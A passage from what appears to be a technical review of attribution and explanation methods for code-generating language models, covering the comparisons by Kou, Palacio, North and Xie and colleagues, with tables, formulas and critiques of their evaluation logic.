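- Six methods added up attention weights, from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the task or while it wrote the code.
- Four methods used gradients, alone or multiplied by the input, again during reading or writing.
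- Two methods changed the prompt. SHAP deletes varying sets of tokens to estimate Shapley values. BERT masking replaces one token at a time with a guess by the language model BERT, has the code model write the program again, and compares the new program with the old one.

The comparison did not include LRP. The most similar method it included was ordinary input times gradient, which did far worse than AttnLRP in the subject-verb test of Arras and colleagues.

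The table shows how well some of the rankings matched the words the programmers marked, averaged over the five open models. F1 combines precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that the programmers had marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that were top-ranked. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Method | F1, top 5 | Alpha, top 5 | F1, top 10 | Alpha, top 10 |
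|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 0.27 | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| Input times gradient, writing | 38.3% | 0.22 | 47.9% | 0.31 |
| Gradient, writing | 37.5% | 0.21 | 46.7% | 0.29 |
| Attention in last layer, writing | 30.9% | 0.10 | 47.2% | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.11 | 41.5% | 0.18 |
| Attention in first layer, writing | 26.9% | 0.05 | 43.4% | 0.21 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that all six models consistently diverge from programmers, but the measured divergence depends heavily on the method. For CodeGen's top five tokens, F1 was 9.0 percent with attention from the first layer and 47.1 percent with BERT masking, although the model, tasks and human labels were the same. A low F1 could mean that the model neglects what programmers find important or that the method misrepresents the model, and this comparison can't show which.

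A random ranking would have been a useful baseline. Its precision would be about the same for any number of top tokens, whereas a good ranking is most precise at the top. SHAP's precision on CodeGen was 33.0 percent for the top five tokens, 32.9 percent for the top ten and 33.0 percent for the top 20, and it was nearly as flat on the other models. By this measure, SHAP's rankings agreed with the programmers about as well as random ones would, perhaps because SHAP used only 50 altered versions of each prompt.

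Yet the 22 students in a follow-up study liked SHAP best. They looked at CodeGen's programs for eight tasks, with ten tokens highlighted by each of three methods. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well the highlights matched their own attention, giving SHAP 5.13 and input times gradient 4.59. Over the full set of tasks, input times gradient had matched the marked words better on the same model, with an F1 of 49.2 percent against 41.1 for SHAP. The eight tasks may have been unusual, but the reversal suggests that marking words in advance and rating highlights measure different things, and the FeatureSHAP survey collected only ratings.

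Agreement with programmers also didn't rise with a model's ability to solve the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67 percent of them, far more than any other model, but with BERT masking, its top five tokens matched the words programmers marked less well than any other model's did. CodeParrot had the highest alpha in the whole comparison, 0.48, but solved fewer than 4 percent of the tasks.

### Grouping tokens by syntax or by section

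Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, introduced CodeQ, the method behind the small token sets that Khati and colleagues compared with developers' own explanations. For each generated token $w_t$, CodeQ starts with an empty context and adds earlier tokens one at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the probability of $w_t$:

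$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \Big\{ \arg\max_{j \notin r^{(k)}} P\big(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}}\big) \Big\}$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ is the set after $k$ steps. The search stops when the selected tokens alone make $w_t$ the model's top prediction. The resulting set, called a rationale, can contain tokens from both the prompt and the generated prefix. Ordinary models are not trained on such fragments, so CodeQ needs a model fine-tuned to handle incomplete contexts. Fine-tuning helps meet the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, but the rationales then explain the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

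A CodeQ rationale and an LRP heatmap can differ even if both are faithful. If either of two sentences about letter case is enough to produce `lower`, CodeQ's search can stop after taking tokens from one of them, while LRP may give relevance to both. A small overlap between the rationale and the heatmap would therefore be weak evidence against either method.

CodeQ next assigns each token to a category. Code categories come from the syntax tree, a parser's breakdown of a program into expressions, loops, conditions and so on. Natural-language words go into categories such as nouns and verbs.

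The finding that indentation and punctuation far outweigh conditional logic is based on token counts. In prompts consisting mostly of code, the rationales contained about 36,600 punctuation tokens per trial, compared with 328 from conditionals and 261 from loops. Palacio and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on shallow syntax. But programs contain far more punctuation than loop keywords, so punctuation has more chances to enter a rationale. The median probabilities don't suggest that a typical punctuation token mattered more, since the median was lower for punctuation (0.058) than for conditionals (0.070) or loops (0.092). The "errors" category, which presumably holds text that the parser could not analyse, was larger than punctuation, with about 180,000 tokens.

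The influences also changed with the prompt. Nouns had an average influence of 0.167 on Boolean tokens when the prompt contained only a natural-language description, and 0.102 when it was mostly code. Findings from code completion may therefore not hold for prompts that are mainly instructions.

Palacio and colleagues defend grouping tokens into syntactic categories on the grounds that it cut entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, by roughly half. But merging outcomes can never raise entropy, so a random grouping would tend to lower it too. The drop therefore leaves open whether syntax is the right way to group tokens.

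For a second model, which wrote unit tests for Java methods, they also grouped tokens by part of the input, which is much closer to grouping by prompt section. The method under test had the highest average influence, at 0.5, followed by its signature at 0.22 and its class at 0.14. The fields of the class averaged only 0.006 but had the most tokens, about 11,000. Here too, which section looks most important can depend on whether influence is averaged or totaled.

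Grouping relevance by syntax shows what kind of text the model draws on, but not where that text is in the prompt. In the `unique_words` prompt, `word` in the example function and `words` in the task are both identifiers, so a programmer can't tell from a high score for identifiers which section to edit. The section scores of Huang and colleagues show which section matters, but not what kind of text matters within it. LRP scores individual tokens, so one can group them by both syntax and section. If most of the example function's relevance lay on its indentation and colons, replacing its algorithm might achieve little, even if the function ranked first among the sections.

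CodeQ's user study also found a difference between the tokens people mark and the explanations they accept. For code completion, the rationales had little in common with the tokens that participants chose themselves, yet 53.6 percent of participants agreed with the rationales after seeing them.

### Low scores and unmet requirements

A mismatch between an attribution and a programmer's reading is more informative if the program contains a checkable error. Kou and colleagues looked for such cases in 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4. One task asked for a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's program required at least one "b". BERT masking ranked none of the words "followed by zero or more" among the top tokens.

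Kou and colleagues could explain 57 of the errors (27 percent) with the scores. In 25 of these, the important word had a high score but the model misinterpreted it, for example by computing a factorial when the task asked for a Bell number. In the other 32, or 15 percent of the sample, a low score pointed to the neglected text. They looked only at incorrect programs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The scores explained 31 percent of CodeGen's errors but only 3 of 39 by GPT-4, the stronger model.

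North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo tried to use low scores automatically in *Code Gradients*, an undated research preview from Durham University that tests models from 2023. They hypothesize that the generated code is most likely to violate the requirement with the lowest gradient. In their opening example, they asked CodeLlama for a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The program never checked for a number, and that requirement had the lowest score. When they told the model to pay close attention to it, the model added the check.

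#### How the gradients become a score

The method computes the gradient of each output prediction with respect to each input token's embedding, using SmoothGrad, and takes the length of the resulting vector. It then keeps the largest value that an input token reaches for any output token:

$$g_i = \max_j \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $f_j$ is the prediction of output token $j$. To get one score per requirement, North and colleagues tried the average and the maximum of its tokens' values, each with and without first removing outliers. They had noticed that commas and line breaks sometimes had very high gradients.

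Taking the maximum over the output works well because a requirement that affects only `word.lower()` keeps its high score, whereas an average over the whole program would dilute it. Taking the maximum over a requirement's own tokens is riskier. A longer requirement has more chances to contain one large value, so short requirements would more often appear to be ignored.

#### The test

North and colleagues split the descriptions of HumanEval's 164 problems into requirements by hand. After a model wrote a program, they asked it to rewrite the program with close attention to the lowest-scoring requirement. As a baseline, they did the same with a randomly chosen requirement. They also computed the results for rewriting only the programs that failed their tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, using the maximum as the score.

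| Model | First attempt | All rewritten, lowest gradient | All rewritten, random | Failures rewritten, lowest gradient | Failures rewritten, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| WizardCoder 3B | 13.4 | 15.9 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.7 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 43.3 |

When the models rewrote every program, choosing the lowest gradient did better than choosing at random on three of the four models. Over all four, the gradient method fixed 24 programs and broke 13 that had been correct, while random choice fixed 27 and broke 29. The gradient method's advantage therefore came from breaking fewer correct programs. This doesn't fit the hypothesis, because if low gradients identified the violated requirements, the method should have fixed more programs than random choice did.

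Even these differences are uncertain. The published results for the random baseline are inconsistent. For CodeLlama 13B, they show four fixed programs but no gain from rewriting only the failures. North and colleagues also warn that few programs switched between failing and passing.

They also never compared the gradients directly with the requirements that each program had violated. A direct test would give every requirement its own unit test, such as one that passes "Apple" and "apple" to `unique_words`, and check whether violated requirements score lower than fulfilled ones. This would be valuable for LRP because it relies on the code's behaviour and needs no judgement about what the model should have read. It would still test whether low scores are useful rather than whether they are faithful, since a model can use a requirement and misunderstand it.

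The weak result for gradients is little evidence of how AttnLRP would perform, because North and colleagues used SmoothGrad. In deletion tests by Achtibat and colleagues on Llama 2-7B, a close relative of CodeLlama, SmoothGrad did far worse than AttnLRP.

### When attribution methods agree

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether methods that agree with each other also agree with measured effects. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small neural network used 116 of these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored each feature's influence on this prediction with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of input times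 gradient. They then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

The rankings of the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was much lower:

| Method | Correlation with other methods | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
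|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 and 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 and 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0.42 and 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

No correlation with the signed effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. With a linear classifier in place of the neural network, the three methods agreed perfectly because their formulas are identical for a linear function. Their correlation with the size of the effects was still only 0.26.

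Some agreement among AttnLRP, CP-LRP and input times gradient is built in, because AttnLRP shares most of its rules with CP-LRP and is itself a form of input times gradient. In a closely similar case, AttnLRP's scores for the two image classifiers of You and colleagues agreed with each other but not with the effect of removing pixels.

#### How far the result carries over

The figures don't carry over to prompt tokens. Xie and Al-Moubayed studied internal features of GPT-2, a small, old model, and did not test LRP. Their scores explained the added classifier, but the effects they measured were changes in GPT-2's own logits. A method could have explained the classifier perfectly and still done badly, much as an attribution of a logit can fail a test that measures log probability. A fair test on a prompt would attribute and measure the same output, and the correlations might well be higher.

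What does carry over is the logic. Two methods can make the same mistake, so a high correlation between them is compatible with no correlation between either and the truth. Disagreement tells one more. If two rankings have a correlation of $r$ with each other, they cannot both have a correlation with the true ranking above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

This limit is 0.84 for $r = 0.42$ and 0.71 for two unrelated rankings. So if AttnLRP and a second method rank the sections of a prompt in unrelated orders, at least one of them is substantially wrong about what both are supposed to measure.

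Another experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed is relevant to finding ignored requirements. They edited sentences so that the source of a change in sentiment was known, then checked whether attribution scores could identify the features whose activation had changed. When they inserted a clause with a sentiment word, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted such a word, this fell to 52 percent, barely above chance, because a feature that is no longer active leaves little to attribute. By analogy, a high score may be better evidence that a requirement influenced the code than a low score is that it didn't, though nobody has tested this for prompts.

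They also found that, when the classifier was the neural network, scores averaged over 2,000 sentences predicted the size of the effects among the features active in a given sentence better than that sentence's own scores did (0.37 against 0.08). The averaged scores were worse at predicting the direction of the effects (−0.44 against 0.09). An average over many prompts and programs, like the one Huang and colleagues computed, may therefore identify sections that usually matter but still mislead a programmer about a particular program.

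Agreement between methods is most useful when they fail for different reasons. AttnLRP can be wrong because of its propagation rules, while measuring the effect of removing a section can be wrong because the shortened prompt is unusual. These problems have little in common, so a shared mistake is less likely when these two methods both rank the requirement first for `lower` than when AttnLRP and CP-LRP both do.
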